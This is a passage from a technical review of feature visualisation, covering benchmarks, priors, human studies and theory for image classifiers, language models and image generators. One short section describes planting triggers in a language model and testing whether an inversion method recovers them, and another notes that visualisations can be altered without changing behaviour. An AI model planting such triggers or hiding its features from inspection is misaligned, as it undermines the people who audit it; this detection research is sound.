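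Fel and colleagues say that the mask does not significantly affect any of the scores. That fits the logit and FID results, but removing the mask worsened the plausibility distance by 46, compared with 27 for removing the noise. The ranking of methods is also more reliable than the absolute scores. In the same paper's main comparison, MACO has a plausibility distance of 1473 and an FID of 230.68 for FlexiViT, but it still comes out ahead of the Fourier method.

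The table gives no logits for real photographs, so we can't tell whether 5.12 is below FlexiViT's normal range, which would suggest that the prior is too strong, or whether 11.7 is above it. Testing intermediate crop sizes and noise levels would also have shown whether realism falls gradually or suddenly.

### *VITAL*'s benchmark

*VITAL* compares methods on ResNet-50 using three pictures for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy here is the share of pictures that ResNet-50 itself assigns to the intended class.

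| Pictures | Accuracy (%) | FID | CLIP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 29.43 | 360.74 | 12.87 |
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100 | 35.76 | 29.90 |
| DeepInversion, one image at a time | 100 | 123.77 | 4.73 |
| *VITAL* | 99.90 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.11 |

The studied network's accuracy on the generated images is a poor guide to setting the strength of the prior. DeepInversion reaches 100 per cent accuracy both in batches and on single images, but CLIP recognises fewer than one in twenty of the images generated one at a time. Low accuracy does show that the search has failed to produce images that the network assigns to the class.

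MACO's 29.43 per cent is surprisingly low, given that in Fel and colleagues' own tests on a related network, ResNetV2, six other classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's pictures. The networks and some of the settings differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the gap suggests that a method's score depends heavily on who tunes it. *Feature Visualization* had already warned that such settings make methods hard to compare fairly.

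The FID values favour methods that fit the statistics of real images. *VITAL* matches the activations of 50 photographs of the class in ResNet-50's layers, and FID compares the generated images' activations in one of that network's layers with those of real photographs. DeepInversion matches stored means and variances, which is close to what FID measures. It has the best FID but much lower CLIP accuracy than *VITAL*, probably because its stored statistics mix all the classes, while *VITAL* uses photographs of the class CLIP is tested on.

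In an experiment in *VITAL*'s appendix, adding 20 photographs of other classes to the references worsened FID from 58.79 to 113.30 and lowered CLIP accuracy from 66.62 to 47.30 per cent. ResNet-50 was the same throughout and its accuracy stayed at 99.93 per cent, so the change came from the prior. In another test, reducing the references from 50 photographs to 5 improved FID to 40.30 but lowered CLIP accuracy to 57.60 per cent. A researcher who tuned for FID alone would therefore choose the prior fitted to five photographs, which is close to overfitted.

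CLIP accuracy is independent of ResNet-50, but it doesn't measure realism either. For the vision transformer ViT-L-16, *VITAL*'s pictures scored 68.17 per cent and real photographs 64.78. *VITAL* acknowledges that its pictures look painted, so they can hardly be more realistic than photographs. They may score higher because they contain more of the features that go with the class's name.

The FID values in the two papers are not comparable. Fel and colleagues compute FID with Inception v3 from 500 images, while *VITAL* uses ResNet-50 and about 3000 images. Small samples tend to inflate FID, which also depends on the scale of the network's activations, so doubling them all would quadruple it. MACO's scores of 312.66 for ResNetV2 in one paper and 360.74 for ResNet-50 in the other therefore don't show that MACO works better on ResNetV2.

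Even within *VITAL*, the network used for FID matters a great deal. For pictures of another transformer, ViT-L-32, the scores are:

| Network used for FID | MACO | Fourier method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 280.77 | 331.86 |
| ViT-L-32 | 2318.90 | 1983.09 |

MACO scores better on one measurement and worse on the other for the same pictures. *VITAL* says it computes FID with ResNet-50 for all networks, but its main table gives the values computed with each studied network. Anyone recording FID in step 6 should name the network used to compute it, and preferably choose one that neither the search nor the prior has used.

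### Choosing by eye

Yosinski and colleagues had none of these scores in 2015. They made pictures with 300 random combinations of their penalties and chose four complementary combinations by eye. One favoured coarse patterns, another fine ones, and a third produced only sparse outlines. They thought all four together often gave a better idea of what a unit detects than the best one alone.

When researchers choose settings by how recognisable the pictures are, their taste becomes a further prior. It favours some images over others regardless of the network, but it does not appear in the paper's formulas. If a network relied on a fine texture that people find meaningless, every setting that showed the texture would produce worse-looking pictures, and the researcher would probably choose a setting that blurred it.

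The effect is limited because choosing 4 settings out of 300 adds at most about 28 bits of information, far too little to describe a gorilla. The choice can make all the pictures smoother or sparser, but the gorilla's face must come from elsewhere. Yosinski and colleagues also saw beetles with coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, although none of their penalties contains information about beetles. A researcher's taste has more influence when pictures are selected one class at a time, as Yosinski and colleagues did for some of their figures. They put nine pictures for each of the 1000 classes online, which lets readers check the selection.

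Researchers keep a change to the method if it makes the pictures easier to understand. An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explainable AI, compares this practice with adjusting a statistical analysis until the result is significant. Pictures produced this way cannot test whether networks learn features that people understand. The essay accepts such work as exploration, which can suggest what a unit does, but recommends that anyone testing a hypothesis fix the procedure in advance.

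A researcher could tune the settings on 50 classes, freeze them, and publish every prototype for the other 950. Choosing the settings by CLIP accuracy rather than by eye would make the choice reproducible, but it would still favour recognisable pictures, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote. Visual judgements and scores also disagreed in *VITAL*'s tests. *VITAL* reports that MACO's pictures were easier to read at 1024 pixels than at 224, yet at the higher resolution CLIP accuracy fell from 12.87 to 1.60 per cent, and ResNet-50 assigned only 2.10 per cent of the pictures to the intended class.

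## Testing whether the prototype is representative

Even a well-tuned search produces only one image, but many classes have no single typical form. ImageNet's photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit, a cashier at work, or a shopfront seen from the car park. A prototype showing only fruit can be realistic and activate the class unit strongly but still misrepresent the class.

A single search can also mix the forms. If nothing determines whether a pepper should be red or green, part of the image may develop towards a red pepper and part towards a green one. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* attributes some of the odd colours and disconnected fragments in earlier prototypes to this mixing, and instead makes a separate image for each form.

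### One picture for each form of a class

The method finds the forms by sorting real photographs into groups:

1. Run the class's training photographs, about 1300 of them, through CaffeNet and record the 4096 activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, then use t-SNE to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
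4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre.
5. Run activation maximization from that average image instead of from noise.

The ten pictures for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, green peppers on the plant and peppers on a cutting board. For "movie theater", some pictures showed rows of seats and others showed the front of the building at night. The same procedure works for hidden units, using the 1000 validation images that activate the unit most instead of the class's photographs. The resulting pictures hardly differed in CaffeNet's first two layers, but from the third layer on they differed more and more, at first in rotation and colour and eventually in the kind of object. One picture may therefore be enough for a unit that detects an edge, but rarely for a class.

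The average image used to start the search also acts as a prior. Fifteen green peppers average to a green blur, so the green of the finished pepper may come mostly from that blur rather than from the network. CaffeNet classified one of the "grocery store" pictures as "custard apple" and another as "fig", with "grocery store" second. An unregularised search could easily have put "grocery store" first, so the starting image and the other priors must have affected the result. To see how much the starting image contributes, a researcher could begin the search for an unrelated class, such as "lemon", from the pepper averages and check which pepper features remain.

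The researcher chooses the number of pictures in advance, so it does not show how many forms there are. The clusters also depend on the network's activations. If the last hidden layer did not distinguish red peppers from green ones, the two colours would share clusters and the averages would mix them again.

A diversity term produces several pictures without using photographs. The program searches for n images together and maximises

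Σ_i a(x_i) − γ Σ_{i<j} s(x_i, x_j),

where s measures the similarity of two images and γ is the price of similarity. *Feature Visualization* computes s from the pairs of channels that tend to be active together in one layer of the network, which captures style and texture more than layout.

The result depends heavily on γ. Suppose a red pepper gives an activation of 10, a green one 9, and the best picture of anything else 8. Let s be 1 for two pictures of the same kind and 0 otherwise, and let the program make three pictures. Three red peppers score 30 − 3γ, two red and one green score 29 − γ, and one red, one green and one other object score 27. The search returns only red peppers if γ is below 0.5, and includes a non-pepper if γ is above 2. *Feature Visualization* warns of this and mentions unrelated eyes that appeared in the pictures. A researcher who sees an unexpected form should therefore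 check that it also activates the unit strongly in a search without the diversity term.

### The most likely input and a typical one

Each of these pictures is still a peak, and a peak can be far from typical, as the earlier example of a Gaussian over pixel values showed. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers), the Gaussian's peak has a norm of 0, while random draws have norms near 388.

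The reason is that there is almost no room near the centre. In d dimensions, the number of possible points at distance r grows as r^(d−1), while the density falls as exp(−r²/2). The product

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2)

is largest at r = √(d − 1), which is 388 here. The norms vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so more than 99 per cent of draws have a norm between 386 and 390.

An unusually high likelihood is therefore as much a warning as an unusually low one. For the Gaussian, the log-density of a random draw averages about 75,264 nats below the peak, with a standard deviation of 274, so the blank image, which is at the peak, lies 274 standard deviations above the average. A researcher whose expert provides log p(x) can make the same comparison by computing it for the prototype and for some real members of the class. If the prototype's value is far above all of theirs, the prototype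 is more regular than any of them, perhaps because it lacks the clutter and grain of ordinary photographs.

Density also tends to peak at forms of the class that vary little. Suppose that 90 per cent of bell pepper photographs come from kitchens and gardens and vary with a standard deviation of 1, while 10 per cent are studio shots that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one number describes each photograph, the density reaches 0.36 among the ordinary photographs and 0.40 among the studio shots. If two independent numbers describe it, the studio peak is 11 times as high as the ordinary one. The most likely image is therefore a studio shot, even though most photographs are not. Drawing many images from p(x | c), as Zhou and colleagues try to do, would show the two forms in proportion to how common they are.

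Maximising the activation also distorts the prototype, because it selects for extreme responses as well as likely inputs. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), Bladon and Bent optimised images using a model that predicts human brain activity. For a face-selective region, the predicted response to the optimised images was about four times as high as the predicted response to a real photograph of a face.

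### Comparing activations layer by layer

A prototype that doesn't look like a typical member of its class could still activate the same units as real members do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) introduces a test for this. Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate some of the same units throughout the network. If the "cat" prototype shows what the network uses to process real cats, it should activate those units too.

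They made prototypes for the classes of Inception-V1, the network that the earlier comparisons call GoogLeNet, using the method of *Feature Visualization*. For each layer l, they measured how similarly the network responds to two images by the Spearman correlation of the activations. This compares only the rank order of the activations, so an activation that is twice as high counts the same if its rank is the same. With ρ_l for the average correlation over many pairs, the scaled score is

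s_l = (ρ_l(prototype, same class) − ρ_l(different classes)) / (ρ_l(same class) − ρ_l(different classes)).

The score is 1 if the prototype resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. Suppose that, in some layer, the average correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.34 between the cat prototype and a cat photograph. The score is then (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.2.

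The prototypes scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, but the score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

A score near 0 is unsurprising in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a prototype may differ from photographs there. But the low scores continue into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good prototype of a cat should have something in common with real cats. The rise in the last layers is weak evidence of a good prototype, because the search maximises the output directly and the layers just before it must produce that output. Similar activation in a late layer also doesn't prove that the prototype and the photographs produced it in the same way.

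The test could reward the wrong prior. Photographs of birds resemble one another partly because many of them contain branches and sky. A prototype that correctly leaves out the branch loses that part of the similarity, while a strong prior can increase the similarity by adding a branch for no good reason. Geirhos and colleagues call the test a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, so passing it does not prove that a prototype is representative. A prototype that fails can still be useful to someone looking for faults, because an input that reaches the "cat" output by an unusual route may be what they want to find.

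The published scores are for one method on one network. A generator trained on photographs would probably raise them, as would *VITAL*, which is designed to match activations to those of real photographs. A high score for *VITAL* would not be evidence about the class output's weights, because its standard class pictures do not depend on those weights.

Anyone who applies the test to a new prior should therefore score the prototypes, photographs of the class that the prior has never used, and pictures made by the prior alone, which are the control described earlier. The photographs should score about 1, which confirms that the calculation works. The control shows how much of the score comes from the prior alone. If the prior is a general generator, the control should score near 0, so a high score for the prototypes would be evidence about the network. If the prior uses references chosen from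 the class, the control will already score high, and the prototypes' score adds little evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will without noticeably changing its behaviour on real images.

### What a maximum reveals about the rest of the function

Better priors might be expected to close the gap between prototypes and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any maximum can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every input. A user of feature visualisation learns the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, and the activations there:

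Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

The user then applies some rule D, as clever as we like, to predict the activation for every other input. A trivial rule always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max, and so is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every D and every f, there is another function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) for which

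max_x |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

This remains true if the user knows that f is a neural network, that it was trained by minimising its error on data, or that it never falls as the input values rise. In each case, the user cannot even be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Two simple response functions illustrate the problem. Let x measure how closely an image resembles the prototype, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A strict unit responds only when x is close to 1, while a lenient unit responds whenever x is above 0. Each function consists of two straight line segments, so a very small neural network can compute it.

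| Resemblance x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unit | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Lenient unit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so activation maximization gives the same prototype for both. For an image halfway between these two points, a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.44 for either unit, and any other prediction is worse for one of them. Sharper bends would bring the error as close to 0.5 as we like.

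The prototype of a weighted sum can also mislead when the input contains more than one number. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, then 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂ are both highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), the first sum is 0.99 and the second is 0.01. The shared prototype, (1, 1), contains both features but doesn't show which one matters more.

These are worst cases. The theorem proves that a misleading f′ exists, but not that training would ever produce it, and a rule that fails on a few strange units could still be right about most units in real networks. The theorem also uses the largest error over all inputs, including static, while a user may care only about photographs. It is therefore compatible with people predicting activations better after seeing prototypes.

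Extra knowledge about the function also helps. If the activation can't change by more than L per unit of distance, then

f(x) ≥ f_max − L‖x − x_max‖,

so inputs close enough to the prototype must have a high activation. In the example above, L = 1 rules out both the strict and the lenient unit and leaves only f(x) = x, whereas L = 9 allows both. Ordinary image classifiers have a large L, because a tiny change to a photograph can change their answer completely. Robust training limits this sensitivity near the training data, so a robust network's prototype may say more about similar inputs, as well as being easier to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues likewise suggest building networks with a structure that makes their visualisations more reliable.

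The theorem is also about the highest point in the whole input space, without a prior. A prior changes what the user learns. If we look for the highest weighted sum among inputs of norm 1 instead, the two prototypes are about (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), and they reveal which feature matters. That works because we know the unit to be linear. For an unknown function, the result of a penalised search gives much less. If x* maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R is any penalty, then every other input satisfies

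a(x) ≤ a(x*) + λ(R(x) − R(x*)).

This inequality puts an upper bound on the activation of other inputs, but no lower bound. However realistic the prototype of a pepper is, every photograph of a pepper could still produce an activation of zero. We can only rule this out by running real photographs through the network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always together with other evidence such as real images.

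### Predicting activations from prototypes

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a prediction task to test how much people learn from prototypes in practice, which worst-case proofs cannot settle. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate a channel in Inception-V1 and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly. The example images were either synthetic, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, or real photographs from ImageNet.

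Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with real ones. Without example images, they were close to the chance level of 50 per cent. They were also more confident with real images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, and no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is how publications often present a prototype, accuracy dropped to 64 per cent with a synthetic image and 73 per cent with a real one. Channels picked for their readable visualisations did only slightly better than randomly chosen ones, so the weak results were not due to an unlucky choice of channels.

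Real examples have an obvious advantage when the question is about real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. This is fair for most purposes, but not when searching for faults that no ordinary photograph triggers. Borowski and colleagues also made the task as easy as possible by choosing the two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, and they studied channels inside the network rather than class outputs.

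The accuracies overstate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with real examples from two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which contain little information about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, apparently by using the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer.

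This particularly undermines comparisons between networks. In earlier data, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but relative to these new baselines the transformer scores higher. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the same kind of task to conclude that bigger models and datasets do not make single units easier to interpret. That conclusion would be worth checking against such baselines. The advantage of real images over synthetic ones is better supported, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed no weakly activating images.

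### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The supposed advantage of optimised images is that they separate the feature that drives a unit from whatever usually accompanies it. People who have seen them should therefore be good at predicting how the unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of Inception-V1 and made two versions of each, covering a square of 90 by 90 pixels in a different place. In one version the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the version with the higher activation.

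Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. One group saw nine synthetic images optimised to differ from one another. Three others saw nine real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth group saw no examples.

| Task | No examples | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph, nine strong and nine weak examples (10 people) | near 50 | 82 | 92 |
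| The same, second experiment (23 people) | – | 72 | 91 |
| Choose a photograph, one strong example | – | 64 | 73 |
| Choose between two covered versions, nine strong examples | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. In the covering task, the last column also gives the range for the mixed and blurred examples.

Synthetic images were slightly better than no examples and no better than real ones. A simple rule that keeps the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent without any knowledge of the channel. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the people recruited online, so inattention does not explain the low scores.

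The accuracies are uncertain by 3 to 5 points each, so the study could have missed a true advantage of two or three points for synthetic images over real ones. The fixed-size square is also imprecise, because it may cover the bird and half the branch at once. But if prototypes isolated what drives a unit, one would expect an advantage of more than a few points. The results also weaken the case for diversity as a remedy, since the study already used nine different synthetic images.

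### MACO and *VITAL* with human participants

Both experiments used the older Fourier method, so a different prior might do better. Fel and colleagues tested MACO with the covering task on class units in VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their 174 participants saw prototypes made with the Fourier method, MACO prototypes with or without the transparency mask, or no prototypes.

People chose correctly significantly more often with MACO's prototypes than with the Fourier ones. The mask made no significant difference. Accuracy with the Fourier prototypes did not differ significantly from accuracy with no prototypes. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the other two networks. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and that the Fourier method does not.

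This is good evidence that the choice of prior matters to viewers. These two comparisons alone do not show whether MACO helps in absolute terms, because the Fourier prototypes could have been slightly worse than no prototypes. The experiment also lacked a group with real photographs, which had matched or beaten synthetic images in both earlier experiments.

A further problem with class units is that participants can answer correctly without knowing anything about the network. A participant who recognises a MACO prototype as a white shark can use ordinary knowledge of sharks to pick the photograph in which the shark is less covered. The words "white shark" might have helped just as much. A more recognisable prototype would therefore raise the score even if the prior had supplied all the recognisable parts. To find out whether the prototype conveys what the network has learned, a test would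 need photographs in which the network relies on something other than the object, such as the ruler beside a skin lesion.

*VITAL* reports a study with 58 participants that mostly measures whether people can recognise the pictures. It had three parts:

- Participants saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture fitted it.
- They rated how well a picture for a hidden unit matched real image patches that strongly activate the unit.
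- They described a class picture in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description came to the class name.

*VITAL*'s pictures did best in all three parts. In the naming task, their median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. At the 5th percentile, *VITAL* scored about 0.5 and the others about 0.25.

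None of the three tasks requires participants to predict anything about the network. The naming task is the most demanding because participants aren't told the class, but *VITAL*'s prior already contains 50 photographs of that class. For hidden units, the method matches its pictures to strongly activating patches, and participants then rated how well the pictures matched such patches. The study is convincing evidence that the method produces what it aims for, but it doesn't show whether viewers learn which features the classifier uses. *VITAL* also did best in a further study, which used multiple-choice questions modelled on earlier protocols and is somewhat closer to a test of understanding.

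### Confidence and a better control

Viewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for such tests, because confidence can be misleading. Colin and colleagues collected about 13,400 answers from 377 people on features of six vision transformers. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but they were worst at locating its features in new photographs, and their descriptions of those features agreed least. The study showed each feature as a MACO picture together with nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps, so we cannot tell from its results what the MACO picture contributed.

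The locating task would suit prototypes well, because it leaves no wrong answer to rule out. Participants click where they expect the feature in a new photograph, and the score depends on how strongly a heatmap marks that place. Colin and colleagues rank the clicked value among all the pixels and rescale the rank so that the photograph's average value counts as 0.5. If 70 per cent of the pixels lie below the average, a click that ranks above 85 per cent of them scores

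0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.75.

This makes a small, sharply defined feature comparable with one that covers half the photograph. The heatmap is only an estimate of where the network responds, although a different heatmap method gave broadly the same ranking of models.

To test a class prototype, a researcher could show separate groups of people the prototype, the photographs that most strongly activate the class, pictures made by the prior alone, or just the class name, then ask every group the same questions about new photographs, including some that the network classifies wrongly. If the prototype group does no better than the name group, they have learned nothing useful about the network from the prototype, however lifelike it is. If they do better than the name group but no better than the photograph group, searching through real images would have worked as well, without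 needing a prior. To test whether a prototype reveals faults that don't show up in real images, the questions would have to include altered images.

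## Making the same choice for text, image generators and brain cells

Researchers also use activation maximization on language models, image generators and living brains. They still have to decide how strong the prior should be, but their options differ in each case. A language model's input is words, which a search cannot change by small amounts. An image generator works on a noisy, compressed code instead of a picture. A brain provides no gradient, but researchers can show a subject the finished picture and record the brain's response.

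### Replacing words one at a time

A language model predicts how a text continues. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Gradient ascent could adjust those numbers, but the result would generally match no token, and rounding to the nearest token can lose much of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements. Their search, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), works as follows:

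1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. Backpropagate through the network to estimate how the objective would change if any other token in the vocabulary replaced the one at each position.
3. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and replace one token in each copy with one from the shortlist.
4. Run all the copies through the network, and keep the best one for each of eight weights of the prior.
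5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts but one, to escape from local peaks.

The estimate in step 2 is much less reliable than a gradient on pixels, because a word can't be replaced in small steps. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the estimate in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which has no prior and which EPO extends. Among the shortlisted tokens, those with the best estimates improved the prompt hardly more often than the rest, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

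As a result, the search often gets stuck. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A low activation may therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the prior was too strong, so trying several starts makes sense before reducing the prior's weight.

### Fluency as an expert

A search for text without a prior usually ends in gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. The usual remedy is to favour fluent text, measured by how well a language model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a prompt t of n tokens and an activation f(t), the objective is

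max_t f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i H_i, with H_i = −log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}).

H_i is the model's prediction loss on token i. These losses add up to −log p(t), so the fluency penalty is an expert in the sense of Montavon and colleagues, with weight λ/n. An accurate density is hard to obtain for photographs, but any language model provides one for text.

Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the network under study and as the expert. This is convenient, but the prior then shares the network's peculiarities. If Pythia assigns too high a probability to an odd phrase, the penalty will not remove it.

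In one experiment, they looked for prompts that make Pythia predict "dog" as the next token. Here f(t) is the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, so a positive value means that "dog" is the top prediction. They rejected any prompt containing "dog", because the search otherwise often just repeats the word, much as a search over images may repeat a fox's ear. They published seven prompts, and the objective above ranks a different one first depending on λ:

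| λ | Best of the seven prompts | Lead of "dog" in logits | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 4.5 |
| 3 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your" | 1.13 | 4.5 |
| 1 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | "canine not running", followed by fragments of code | 4.57 | 8.8 |

Ordinary passages of 12 tokens have an average loss of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The first two prompts are within one standard deviation of that average, and the last is more than four standard deviations above it. Requiring fluency lowers the lead of "dog" from 4.57 to 0.97. With an even more fluent prompt, which ends in "startle a" instead of "startle your", the lead is −1.58 and the model no longer predicts "dog".

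The content changes too. Only the less fluent prompts contain "canine", the clearest clue to what raises the logit. Someone who saw only the prompt for λ = 10 might conclude that the network associates dogs with being startled.

The same trade-off appears inside the network. The activation of one neuron in Pythia's second layer fell from 6.71 at a loss of 12.0 to 2.59 at a loss of 4.4, and to −0.05 at a loss of 3.7.

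Text can also be too likely. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) note that a very low loss often means that the same word is repeated. Such text is the counterpart of the blank image at the peak of a Gaussian. They therefore accept only prompts with a loss between 3 and 9, and choose the one with the highest activation. Like MACO, this method replaces a weight with a fixed limit. However, the upper limit is so generous that even the prompt with fragments of code would pass if Pythia were used to measure the loss.

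### Whether fluency helps the reader

Later work mostly studies features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero for any given input. Each number is a feature, and features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

Two comparisons of EPO and GCG on such features gave opposite results. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts within their range of losses, and EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on 92 per cent of features. When Cardoso and colleagues counted every prompt, GCG reached the higher activation on 63 per cent. The comparisons also differed in their settings, but the opposite results are roughly what one would expect from a prior that trades activation for fluency.

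Fluent prompts can still reveal more than a search through real text. In Graham and colleagues' tests, EPO's prompts activated 95 per cent of the features more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus did. The prompts also showed that one feature with a misleading published description responds mostly to the number "1".

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether the penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. They added it to GCG with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and higher weights led to lower activations. Three raters then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5 for how clearly each prompt showed the feature's pattern. A penalty with weight 1 made no significant difference to the ratings. Without any penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (r = 0.645), and the great majority of prompts that activated a feature more strongly than every real example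 were interpretable.

With images, by contrast, an unregularised prototype with a high activation usually looks like static. One likely reason for the difference is that a text model's vocabulary already acts as a prior. Even gibberish is made of readable pieces, so a reader can pick out "canine" among stray brackets, whereas a single pixel means nothing alone. The raters had also seen a description of each feature and some real examples, so they only had to recognise a known pattern. A reader without that help might benefit more from fluent prototypes.

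The timing of the prior matters as well. For images, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* begins with a strong blur and weakens it. ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, does the reverse and increases the fluency penalty as the search proceeds:

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))),

where t is the round, t_mid is the round at which the weight reaches half its maximum, and s sets how abruptly it rises. ADAPT starts from prompts that it builds partly out of the model's own predictions. In a separate test with GCG, a starting prompt written by a language model led to higher activations than a random one in 62 per cent of cases. Fluency therefore seems more useful for choosing where to start than as a penalty throughout.

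### Training a language model to write the prompt

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, dispense with the penalty. They train a copy of the language model under study to write the activating text itself. The copy receives a direction v in one layer's activations, such as the direction of a feature, and earns a reward of

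s(v, x) = max_t cos(v, h_t(x)),

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t of the text x. Nothing in the reward favours fluency. The prior lies in the copy's starting weights, which already produce ordinary text, and in a first round of training on real passages. It resembles the generators used for images, except that here the generator itself learns to raise the activation.

An independent language model assigned the writer's texts a slightly higher probability than the passages whose activations they were meant to reproduce. A single text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best match among 10 million tokens of real text. As with MACO and the Fourier method, a better prior improved both fluency and activation.

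Although readable, the texts are narrow, a weakness typical of a strong prior. By a standard measure of diversity, eight texts for one feature counted as only 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for real passages. When another language model described features from the texts, its descriptions matched 38 per cent of new passages that activate the feature, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on real passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to the reward, which counts only the best-matching token and contains no diversity term, so the prior may not be the main cause.

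For 6.5 per cent of features, none of 64 texts activated the feature. Failures were more common for features related to lists and tables (29 per cent) than for those related to topics (0.1 per cent). Suitable text does exist, because a language model that had seen real examples could write text that activated the features that the trained writer had failed to activate.

A test with planted triggers gave similar results. De Schamphelaere and colleagues altered the original model so that a particular word or three-digit code set off an unrelated response. They gave the writer the direction that detects the trigger. It recovered the word in 69 per cent of its texts but never recovered the code. In Casper and colleagues' test on images, strong priors likewise did best with ordinary objects. However, a search through real text recovered the code only 5 per cent of the time, so the direction may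 not specify the digits well enough for any method to recover them.

### Searching inside an image generator

In the methods described earlier, a diffusion model supplied the prior for studying a classifier. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* makes the diffusion model itself the object of study. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed code of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the clean code into pixels. The new method, latent visualization by optimization, searches for a code that strongly activates one part of the noise-removing network:

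1. Run the model on its training data, and find up to three noise levels at which the chosen feature is most often active. Treat each level separately.
2. Choose a starting code z.
3. If desired, mix the code with fresh noise, so that the network receives the amount of noise it expects: z_noise = √ᾱ z + √(1 − ᾱ) n. Here n is Gaussian noise, and ᾱ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise level rises.
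4. Backpropagate the feature's activation to z, and adjust z to raise the activation minus the penalties.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 rounds, then decode z into a picture.

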